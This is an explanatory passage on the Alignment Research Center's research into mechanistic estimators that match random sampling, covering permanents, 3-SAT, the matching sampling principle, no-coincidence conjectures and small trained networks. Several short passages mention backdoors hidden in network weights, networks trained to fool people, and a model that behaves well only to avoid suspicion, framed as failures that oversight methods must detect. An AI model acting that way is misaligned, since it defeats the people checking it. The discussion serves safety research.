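ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling for halfspaces and 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. It had already reported success on halfspaces, both in theory and in practice. It has made less progress on the 0/1 permanent.

In 2025, ARC listed the permanent of a random matrix of −1s and 1s among the problems it had solved, but matching sampling on this problem is trivial, according to the 2026 note. The permanent of such an n×n matrix is a sum of n! terms, each 1 or −1, and any two of them are uncorrelated. Guessing zero for the average term has a mean squared error of 1/n!, while sampling N terms has an error of about 1/N. Guessing zero is therefore more accurate until N reaches n!, when there is enough time to compute every term. With 0s and 1s, terms that share entries are correlated, which makes the problem much harder.

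Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a low standard for long products. A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 8 million solutions on average, which is only 6 × 10⁻²⁴ of all assignments. A million random assignments will almost certainly include none of them, so always guessing zero does as well as sampling.

More informative results exist for typical formulas. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan, Greenhill and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1996 prediction by physicists for the number of solutions of random k-SAT, where each clause has k literals. The proof applies when the ratio of clauses to variables is below a threshold, under which distant variables have almost no influence on each other. The result describes the typical count at a given ratio, whereas ARC's estimator uses the particular clauses it receives.

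### Unequal covariances and trained halfspaces

The halfspace method assumes the normals are equally likely to point in any direction. ARC believes it can also handle Gaussian normals with a nonzero mean μ if their variance is the same in every direction except possibly along μ. ARC has no general solution for normals with an arbitrary covariance matrix.

Without rotational symmetry, a component's degree no longer reliably indicates its importance. Suppose the normals vary in only 3 of 100 directions. A degree-4 polynomial in those three directions has 35 coefficients, while a degree-2 polynomial in all 100 variables has 5,151 and could still give a worse estimate. A general method would have to find the important components for each covariance matrix and project onto them quickly enough to compete with sampling.

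Trained halfspaces pose a different difficulty, because training could produce normals for which the remaining product correlates with whatever the estimator discards. The eigenvalue bound limits the average error over random f but allows large errors for particular f. In an extreme case where all the normals are identical, the true probability is 1/2 however many there are, but the degree-1 estimate is 0.41 for two copies and 0.06 for twenty. ARC leaves open whether an estimator for trained halfspaces would need an explanation of what training did, or whether the setting is simple enough to manage without one.

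### Deterministic counting with worst-case proofs

Computer scientists have studied many of the same quantities for decades as part of deterministic approximate counting. They look for algorithms that make no random choices and provably come within a stated factor of the true count for every input of a given type. ARC, by contrast, accepts a large error on an unusual input if the average error is no worse than sampling's. It studies random problems mainly because it regards random networks as the base case for understanding trained ones.

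The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also doesn't require its estimators to be deterministic. Mike Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that an estimator may choose at random which parts of a computation to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest behave the same way.

For permanents, worst-case inputs are much harder than random ones. If the entries of an n × n matrix are independent fair bits, the fixed guess n!/2ⁿ is usually within a small factor of the permanent, with a typical relative error of about 130% for large n. But a worst-case algorithm must also handle the 100 × 100 identity matrix, whose permanent is 1. For that matrix the guess is about 7 × 10¹²⁷, and even an estimate that uses the number of ones in each row and treats the rows as independent gives about 9 × 10⁻⁴³.

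Computing the permanent exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even for 0/1 matrices. A randomized algorithm by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda (2004) approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time. It is far more efficient than drawing permutations uniformly, the kind of sampling that ARC uses as its standard. For a 100 × 100 matrix of fair bits, uniform sampling would need around 2¹⁰⁰ draws to find one permutation that picks only ones.

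Nobody knows whether a deterministic algorithm can do as well. The best proven factor was eⁿ in 1998 and 2^(n/2) in 2018, and even the 2018 factor is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. In September 2026, Kudria, Luo and Majid's *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* gave the first deterministic polynomial-time method whose factor grows more slowly than any exponential cⁿ with c > 1. The method outputs two numbers, L and U, with a proof that the permanent lies between them. The logarithm of U/L is at most a constant times n(log log n)²/log n. The improvement is very gradual, since (log log n)²/log n is about 0.51 for n = 100 and 0.50 for n = 1,000,000.

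Kudria and colleagues get an upper bound on the permanent by adding terms that make the sum easier to approximate. Each term of the permanent matches every row with a different column. The added terms are matchings that leave some rows and columns out, and they can only increase the total because no entry is negative. To keep the increase small, the method first changes the weights of the entries, then corrects for the change.

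For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has a tiny number δ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its permanent is δ, but the sum over all matchings is 2(1 + δ). If we change both diagonal entries to 3, the four matchings have weights 1, 3, 3 and 9, which add up to 16. The weight of the full matching has changed from δ to 9, so we multiply the sum by δ/9 to correct for this. The resulting bound is 16δ/9, which is less than twice the permanent however small δ is.

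Larger weights make the bound tighter but increase the proven running time. The algorithm can approximate the sum because the influence of one part of the matrix on another fades quickly with distance when the weights are limited. The researchers prove how small these distant correlations are, whereas a heuristic estimator would treat them as negligible without proof.

In *Computing the Probability of Intersection*, Barvinok (2025) proves a worst-case result for averages closer to ARC's. Let A₁, …, A_n be bad events, and let [A_i] be 1 if A_i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that none of them happens is the average of the product of the factors 1 − [A_i]. If the events are rare enough and each shares inputs with only a few others, this average can be computed to any chosen relative accuracy from the probabilities that groups of up to about log n events happen together. But Linial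 and Nisan showed in 1990 that when the events can depend on each other in any way, the probabilities for groups much smaller than √n do not determine, even to within a constant factor, the probability that at least one event happens.

Barvinok replaces each factor with 1 − z[A_i]. The average of the product is then a polynomial in z that equals 1 at z = 0 and the target probability at z = 1. The group probabilities give its derivatives at 0. Barvinok proves that the polynomial has no zeros near the segment from 0 to 1 in the complex plane, so a modest number of derivatives at 0 is enough to approximate its value at 1.

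The conditions are strict, although Barvinok thinks they could probably be relaxed. In 3-SAT, the bad event is that a clause fails, which has probability 1/8. If every clause shares variables with five others, the theorem requires this probability to be below 15⁻⁹, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Longer clauses fail less often, but they would need at least 71 literals to qualify. Random halfspaces can't qualify, because x falls outside each one half the time and each one depends on all n coordinates.

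## The conjecture that deductive estimates can match sampling

Cumulant propagation and the random-product method each compete with sampling on one kind of random problem. In 2025 Eric Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectured that for every kind of network, trained or not, a "mechanistic" estimator can compete with sampling if it receives a short description of the network's structure. They call this the matching sampling principle. Nobody has proved it, and it remains partly informal because nobody has formally defined "mechanistic".

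### A first version and its loophole

Let M be an architecture, such as an MLP with a certain number of layers and neurons, and let θ be its weights. The target is the average of M_θ(x) over random inputs x. An estimator G receives θ, an error tolerance ε, and some advice π about the structure of M_θ. In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has advice π at most a constant multiple of θ's own length, such that for every ε > 0:

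- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network;
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- G is mechanistic.

The estimator can take no more time and have no more error than sampling with 1/ε² runs, which is 10,000 runs at ε = 0.01.

The loophole is that someone could find the average by brute force and write it into the advice π, so G would only have to copy it. ARC reasons that an estimator that captures the network's structure should be able to answer many questions about it. The final version therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context. Each context has its own average over x, and the same advice has to work for all of them.

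### The full statement

For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is advice π of length O(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0, G(θ, π, c, ε) is mechanistic, runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), and satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here c and x are uniformly random bit strings, |θ| is the length of θ, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

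In the conjecture, G comes before θ, so a single estimator has to work for every setting of the weights, including settings chosen to defeat it. The advice comes after θ but before ε and c, so it can depend on the weights but not on the accuracy or the context. ARC bounds the error only on average over contexts, because c might encode an arbitrary computer program, and advice written without knowledge of c can't explain that program.

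Contexts make it much harder to put the answers in the advice. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction to the principle, points out that twenty context bits give about a million contexts, and a table with an answer for each would exceed the length limit for a small network. But the table still fits if the architecture has only a few contexts, and a single number is enough if the average hardly depends on c. In those cases, only the requirement to be mechanistic rules out putting the answers in the advice.

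Random networks are a special case in which θ is empty and the context c is the whole set of weights, so there is nothing for the advice to describe. ARC also treats random products as instances of the principle, so its successes on both problems are evidence for the version of the principle without advice.

### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling itself meets the limits on time and error, so the principle would be trivially true without the third condition. The strength of the conjecture therefore depends entirely on the meaning of the undefined word in that condition.

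ARC explains the word "mechanistic" with a test case. Suppose a simple structural argument predicts that a network with n input bits has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the hundred observed outputs and keeps the prediction of 0 for all other inputs. For n = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

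If the network outputs 1 on every input, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC believes that a short explanation of the constant output would then exist. The estimator could answer 1 if given that explanation as advice, but without it, even a hundred identical results don't justify the answer.

According to Jacob Hilton, also at ARC, someone who samples assumes that whatever made the output high on one input is also present on others, without finding out what it was (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). A mechanistic estimator, by contrast, may generalise from one input to another only if it has identified the reason for the high output.

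Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center holds that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He applies this rule to parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a distribution that it worked out from the weights. Otherwise, an estimator could build a complicated object by deduction and then sample that instead of the network. By this rule, the Phase 1 contest entry that used an analytical estimate to correct a sampled average isn't mechanistic.

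Winer shows why the rule still allows random choices by considering the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Among the numbers 1 to 8, three qualify (4, 6 and 1, which has no prime factors), so treating the eight as a sample would give an estimate of 37.5%. A mechanistic estimator could instead start by presuming that each number has a 50% chance of qualifying, independently of the rest. Checking the eight numbers then replaces an expected count of four with an actual count of three and leaves the other billion or so numbers at 50%, so the estimate drops from 0.5 by about a billionth. The reasoning is the same whether we choose the eight numbers in order or at random.

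According to Hilton, ARC's researchers now agree on whether most particular methods count as mechanistic, and few edge cases remain. This is enough to guide their own work. But there isn't yet a definition that an outsider could check a proposed estimator against, so nobody can prove or disprove the full principle as it stands.

### The argument from coincidence

The case for the principle starts with a Boolean circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the gap can't be due to chance. Sampling would start to reveal it after about 10,000 runs. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimator has to take the reason for the gap into account, and ARC considers two possible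 reasons.

Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, like the earlier circuit that counted one coin flip twice. In that case, the advice can specify which inputs are shared, and the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and 1,024 coin flips come up 49% heads quite often. The advice can identify the 10 bits and leave out the 49%, because the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases to get the exact average.

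If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases, the estimator can count each of the others as one half. Its expected squared error, averaged over random circuits of this kind, is then a quarter of what sampling achieves with 512 runs. Because this improvement is only a constant factor, ARC aims to match sampling rather than beat it in general. When part of a computation behaves like coin flips, no explanation can replace checking the cases. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

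The argument depends on what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle, which holds that a discrepancy too large for chance has a reason. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, defends the principle in *Returning to ARC* by arguing that, in the history of mathematics and physics, people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ fits this pattern, since an algebraic identity explains why the heuristic estimate failed. But the record is probably biased towards phenomena that people could explain, because puzzles that nobody can make progress on attract less attention. Christiano also acknowledges that neural networks are an exception so far. For example, nobody can derive how often OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems from its weights, although the rate is easy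 to measure. He attributes this to the network's size and still thinks the principle is very likely true.

The explanation must also be short. ARC expects a short one to exist because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for a network to have far more independent structure than its own description could hold. ARC calls this a philosophical justification and does not offer a proof.

The weakest step in the argument is from a short explanation to a fast estimate. ARC argues that if an estimator still does worse than sampling after it receives π, then π must have left out some of the structure. This makes the principle difficult to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on incomplete advice. The argument also doesn't address the time limit. A complete explanation could be short but take longer to apply than sampling takes. At ε = 1, for example, the estimator has only about as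 much time as a single run of the network takes.

### Advice that nobody can check

The principle doesn't require the estimator to verify its advice, and in some cases it couldn't. Suppose that there is only one context, that θ is 1,000 bits long, and that each θ gives a completely different random function from 20 input bits to 0 or 1. Suppose also that someone chose the θ whose function has the average furthest from one half. A typical function has an average within about 0.0005 of one half. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions has an average of roughly 0.518 or 0.482, which is about 37 times as far from one half.

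Sampling would beat a guess of one half after about 760 runs. A mechanistic estimator that has made 760 runs still counts the other million inputs as one half each, so its estimate barely moves from one half toward the true average. The only useful advice is a bare statement that this function is extreme, and in which direction. The function has no structure to cite as evidence, and the estimator doesn't have time to check the claim.

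ARC accepts such advice because it describes how someone selected θ, which is a real fact about θ. The alternative is to require verifiable advice and multiply the time limit by |θ|. In the example, that would raise the limit from 760 runs to 760,000, enough to check most of the inputs directly. ARC dislikes this version, partly because multiplying the time limit by |θ| would be impractical for a large network.

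An estimate that relies on unverified advice isn't a certificate, because someone who doubts the estimate for a particular network has nothing to check and has to trust the source of the advice.

### Cleverer forms of sampling

The principle compares G with plain Monte Carlo sampling, but better kinds of sampling exist. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from a distribution that makes a rare output common and weights each result to correct for the change. An estimator that only matched plain sampling could easily do worse than importance sampling.

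The reply is to treat the cleverer sampler as a new function to estimate. Let S(θ, r) be the sampler's estimate when its random choices are r, and suppose it is unbiased, so its average over r is the average we want. S is then a function with parameters θ and random input r, like a network, so the principle applies to it. With ε = 1, the principle implies that some mechanistic estimator takes about as long as one run of S and has a squared error no larger than S's variance. If S is 10,000 times as efficient as plain sampling, this estimator is too.

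The argument doesn't give one estimator that works for every budget, because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and a sampler with a larger budget counts as a different architecture. The argument also covers only unbiased samplers, but some useful estimates are biased, such as always guessing zero for a very rare event.

Hilton also describes importance sampling as ordinary sampling for a slightly different problem, and says that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating every sampling method. Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, provided the estimator has access to the training history or to whatever other process selected the parameters.

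### Finding the advice during training

The main statement requires good advice to exist, but it doesn't require a practical way to find it. ARC has another version, called "train and explain", that does. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ, where s fixes the starting weights and the random choice of training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π, in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts.

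In practice, E would run alongside training and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the network. If E takes as long as T, training requires twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The main statement corresponds to the case where both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can find the worst possible weights and E can find the best possible advice.

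E needs to follow the training because a network's structure may not be recoverable from the finished weights. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour on special inputs, which may be infeasible to detect from the weights. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except how the program behaves. But an algorithm that has the seed can replay every step of training, including any step that inserted a backdoor or scrambled the network.

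ARC answers the problem of unverifiable advice with the same idea. If T searches through many random θ for an extreme one, E has access to the search and can report it. If E's reports were often wrong, the estimates would be too inaccurate on average to satisfy the error condition. However, this condition limits only the average error over training runs, so a false report about one particular network could still go unnoticed.

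Christiano considers this version much riskier than the claim that explanations exist, because it requires that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can explain what gradient descent finds. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

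### One estimator for every program

The architecture M can also be a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. The parameters θ are then the program, and ARC stops every program after a million steps. Under the principle, a single estimator could estimate the average output of any such program, given advice about it. This case is as hard as the whole principle, because any other architecture can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its parameters.

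Another version of the conjecture gives the estimator no advice and takes the context c to be a random program. The average error must shrink towards zero as ε does, and each program of a given length makes up a fixed share of that average, about a millionth for 20-bit programs. The estimator must therefore eventually approach the right answer for every program, including the most intricate, and not only for the majority that do nothing interesting. ARC expects that the estimator would have to search for the programs' structure by itself.

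ARC suggests using compression. If a program has structure that would cause an estimator to make errors, that structure should also allow a shorter version of the program. The advice could therefore be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds θ. If this program can't be shortened further, an estimator designed for typical random programs might work on it.

The rebuilding has to be quick. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would exactly reproduce the weights of the game-playing network AlphaZero, but only by repeating its training. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He describes this part of the research as half-baked, and ARC doesn't know whether anyone could find such programs during training.

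### What would count against the conjecture

Problems without advice are the fairest tests, because a failure can't be blamed on incomplete advice. No known mechanistic method matches sampling for random MLPs that are very deep or narrow. Random recurrent networks are probably harder still, because applying the same weights repeatedly lets far more structure arise by chance. If every attempt on these problems failed for years, that would be evidence against the principle. An impossibility proof would be stronger evidence, but without a definition of "mechanistic" it could only rule out particular families of estimators, such as those that track low-order cumulants.

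There is less evidence for or against the conjecture on problems that do need advice. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a trained final layer, but in 2026 Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem where an estimator needs to learn about structure. He said that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". Christiano reports that ARC still can't explain the tiny trained networks in the AlgZoo collection. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

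Comparing the compute needed to explain networks with the compute needed to train them would also be informative. If explanation required steadily more compute relative to training as networks grew, "train and explain" would be false. The main statement could still be true, since it doesn't limit the time spent looking for advice.

Chess is a hard test for both versions of the conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that, if their conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy, without having them play. Christiano accepts this consequence and adds that the estimate should take less computation than playing the games. He expects explaining a chess network to be about as hard as explaining a language model.

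## Trained networks: structure the estimator has to be told about

The estimators that have matched or beaten sampling so far rely on randomness in the problem, such as independent Gaussian weights. Training adjusts weights to reduce the loss, so a dependence among many neurons that would be negligible in a random network can determine a trained network's output. There are too many possible dependences to check them all. ARC proposes giving the estimator the advice described earlier, which would identify the ones that matter.

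### A dependence among ten neurons

Suppose a trained layer has ten neurons that each output 1 or −1. The first nine behave like independent fair coin flips, and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every joint cumulant of two to nine different neurons is zero. But the product of all ten is always 1, so the number of neurons that output −1 is always even. Whether a count is even or odd is called its parity.

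Suppose the network fails whenever the count is even. It then fails on every input. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order nine can't distinguish this layer from ten independent coin flips, so it would estimate the failure probability as one half.

The missing information is a single tenth-order cumulant, which equals 1. In a layer of 256 neurons, the full table of tenth-order cumulants has about 10²⁴ entries, too many to compute. But identifying the right entry takes only 80 bits, 8 for each of its ten neuron indices.

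The scaling law of Wu and colleagues suggests that a cumulant like this is typically around 10⁻¹¹ in a random network of that width, ignoring constants. The next layer's random weights combine these terms with random signs, so they mostly cancel. Training can make one of them large, or set later weights so that many small ones add up. ARC therefore expects that, in trained networks, its algorithm would have to track specific high-order deviations from a Gaussian.

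It is unclear how often this happens. Covariance propagation worked well on the trained digit classifier that Wright and colleagues tested, although only for noise around single images. Fischer and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained on handwritten digits and on a small parity task, and found that means and covariances captured most of the processing in the inner layers, while the first layer also used higher-order correlations in the data.

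### The no-coincidence principle

If the ten neurons were independent, the probability of an even count on 100 random inputs in a row would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. What the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason for such a pattern, and ARC expects the reason to be short. Here, the reason is that the tenth neuron computes the product of the others. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible for mathematical statements.

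In 2025 ARC proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose that in one such circuit, no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the probability of none would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

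The conjecture is that some fast algorithm, given a circuit and a piece of advice, meets two conditions. Every circuit with the property has some reasonably short advice that makes the algorithm accept, and for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. The algorithm may still accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance is evidence of unusual structure but doesn't prove that the circuit has the property.

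Random neural networks could take the place of random circuits, but only if their outputs on different inputs are close to independent. Otherwise it is hard to say how surprising a pattern in the outputs is. The Hermite coefficients c_k of the activation function show when this holds. If two inputs have correlation ρ, a very wide random layer changes their correlation to

(Σ c_k²ρᵏ/k!) / (Σ c_k²/k!),

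where both sums start at k = 0, and the weights have a scale that keeps each neuron's variance at 1. For ReLU, the k = 0 term is positive, so even inputs with no correlation end up with a correlation of 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 0.399, ReLU's mean output, removes that term. Each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so twenty layers reduce it to about 0.2% of its original size.

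*Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, as do suitably shifted versions of ReLU and GELU, but ordinary ReLU and GELU do not. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a setting for the conjecture but do not prove it.

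### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer's weights to match some target function. Let f(x) be the weighted sum of hidden neurons that enters the output's activation function. A wide enough random layer computes so many different functions of x that f can approximate almost any function.

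For example, suppose training produces f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the output is ReLU(f(x)). Since f has mean 0 and variance 1, treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.399, which is 57% higher than the true average of 0.254. Correcting for higher cumulants doesn't help. The fourth cumulant is 24, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to zero. The sixth is 3,000, and correcting for it as well would add about 5. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work for trained second layers, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

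ARC's alternative starts by writing f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional table, which ARC denotes by the Hebrew letter shin. For x₁x₂x₃, a single coefficient of degree 3 describes the whole function. The cumulants of f are then infinite sums over the ways of linking copies of these tables.

The estimator would receive the tables as advice. They are short enough if 1/ε², the number of samples to compete with, is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. The unsolved part in 2025 was adding up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to do this by brute force. Otherwise, it needs a quick way to recognise which terms it can ignore. Converting cumulants into an average output can also be hard, as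 the x₁x₂x₃ example shows.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of much smaller test cases. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update their hidden neurons with the same weights at each step. ARC wants to estimate their accuracy on lists of independent Gaussian numbers.

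| Length of list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The hidden neurons of ARC's hand-built network end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the network always gives the right answer. The trained network is nearly as accurate. It has no biases, so its output is linear within each of several wedges of the (x₀, x₁) plane, and ARC analysed the wedges one by one.

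In the two wedges where errors occur, the answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the boundary between the two answers is tilted slightly from the line x₀ = x₁. The slivers between the two lines cover about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all directions, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation took a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

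ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how unlikely the checks in an explanation were to succeed, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the other four wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, and thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

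The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. It measured the accuracy of its estimates by averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, since an estimate for a single network could be right by luck.

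In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the sixteen hidden neurons do. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one of the recent numbers left out, which helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. But most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC did not account for the errors in its approximations.

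This partial understanding has not produced an estimate of the 95.3% accuracy that is competitive with sampling. Sampling with 10,000 runs would typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private, so others can't check the claim. The result, 0.953019, matches a sampled accuracy to all six digits. An independent sample would need about 45 billion runs to be that precise, which suggests both figures came from the same inputs.

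### Training on an estimate

An estimate computed from the weights has a gradient, so it can replace the sampled loss in training, which Wu and colleagues call mechanistic training. They note that Fischer and colleagues had already used it for small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, starting from separate cumulants for the images in each class. Real-world data can therefore enter through summary statistics, although someone has to compute those from examples first.

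Wu and colleagues tried the method on distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16, and the student had width 8. Both had four hidden layers and took the same 16 Gaussian inputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, this is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

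The researchers treated the two networks as one larger network with no connections between the halves, then used covariance propagation to compute every term. They compared this method with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using 36 sampled inputs per step, which takes a similar amount of computation. They ran both methods for 256 steps and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

Mechanistic distillation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimator has guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. Another is that the mechanistic estimate, though free of noise, has a bias that can push the weights in the same wrong direction at each step. Sampled losses are noisy but correct on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps. Minimising an estimate also favours weights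 for which the estimate is too low.

### What the advice might look like

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected for its low loss, plus a random part. The idea comes from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in mathematics. As a simple example, suppose training adds one strong pattern to a random n × n matrix R, giving R + uvᵀ, where u and v each contain n numbers. The advice could describe the pattern with only 2n numbers, and the estimator could treat the rest of the matrix as random. The researchers leave the details to future work.

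In a related idea from ARC, the advice would describe a distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. This description would be updated after every gradient step, and ARC compares each update to the inductive step of a proof. So far, ARC has results only for the base case, random networks.

This is a version of ARC's compression idea, but the shortest description of the weights isn't quite the right target. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center explains why using two measures from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and it is highest for random strings. But the only important fact about a random string is that it's random. A string's sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has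 low sophistication, and so would random weights.

ARC doubts that compressing the weights will work in exactly this form. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output rather than of the weights.

### Facts with no shorter explanation

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations a natural candidate for the center's main technical risk. Matolcsi argues that some learned facts, which he calls empirical regularities, have no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. They appeared together because of world history, which no analysis of the weights could recover.

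An explanation would have to treat these regularities as given, and Matolcsi doesn't see how to decide which others it may assume. If the explanation could also assume that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to," it would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion.

The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that searches for deeper explanations might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The search could then take far more computation than training the model, and might never reach the parts that matter for safety. When Matolcsi left, ARC had no solution to this problem of allocating effort.

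In the discussion below his post, an ARC researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because realistic models learn from real data. Using a generative network to define the inputs doesn't avoid this, since that network also had to learn from real data.

A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, but "we no longer believe that". It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to need empirical regularities only for data from an unknown distribution. The 432-parameter network's inputs come from a known distribution, a Gaussian, so by this standard ARC can't attribute its failure on that network to brute facts.

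The same reply argues that allocating effort is no longer a problem for computational systems. The advice should capture all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator can handle the remaining detail by computing longer. For real data, ARC would prefer the simplest set of facts from which the network's performance follows. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself and so would be a poor candidate for a brute fact about the data.

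ARC would learn facts about the data from samples and then analyse the network mechanistically. Winer defends this mixture, arguing that training may have optimised a network to fool people, while nobody has optimised nature to do that. In his example, the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from T samples, then compute the network's average output under the fitted Gaussian. The squared error still shrinks as 1/T, but with a smaller constant than if we ran the samples through the network and averaged the outputs. If the true mean is 0 and the network is a single ReLU, the error is about 27% lower for large T. This improvement depends on the inputs being Gaussian, and ARC has spent very little time on more realistic data.

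## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

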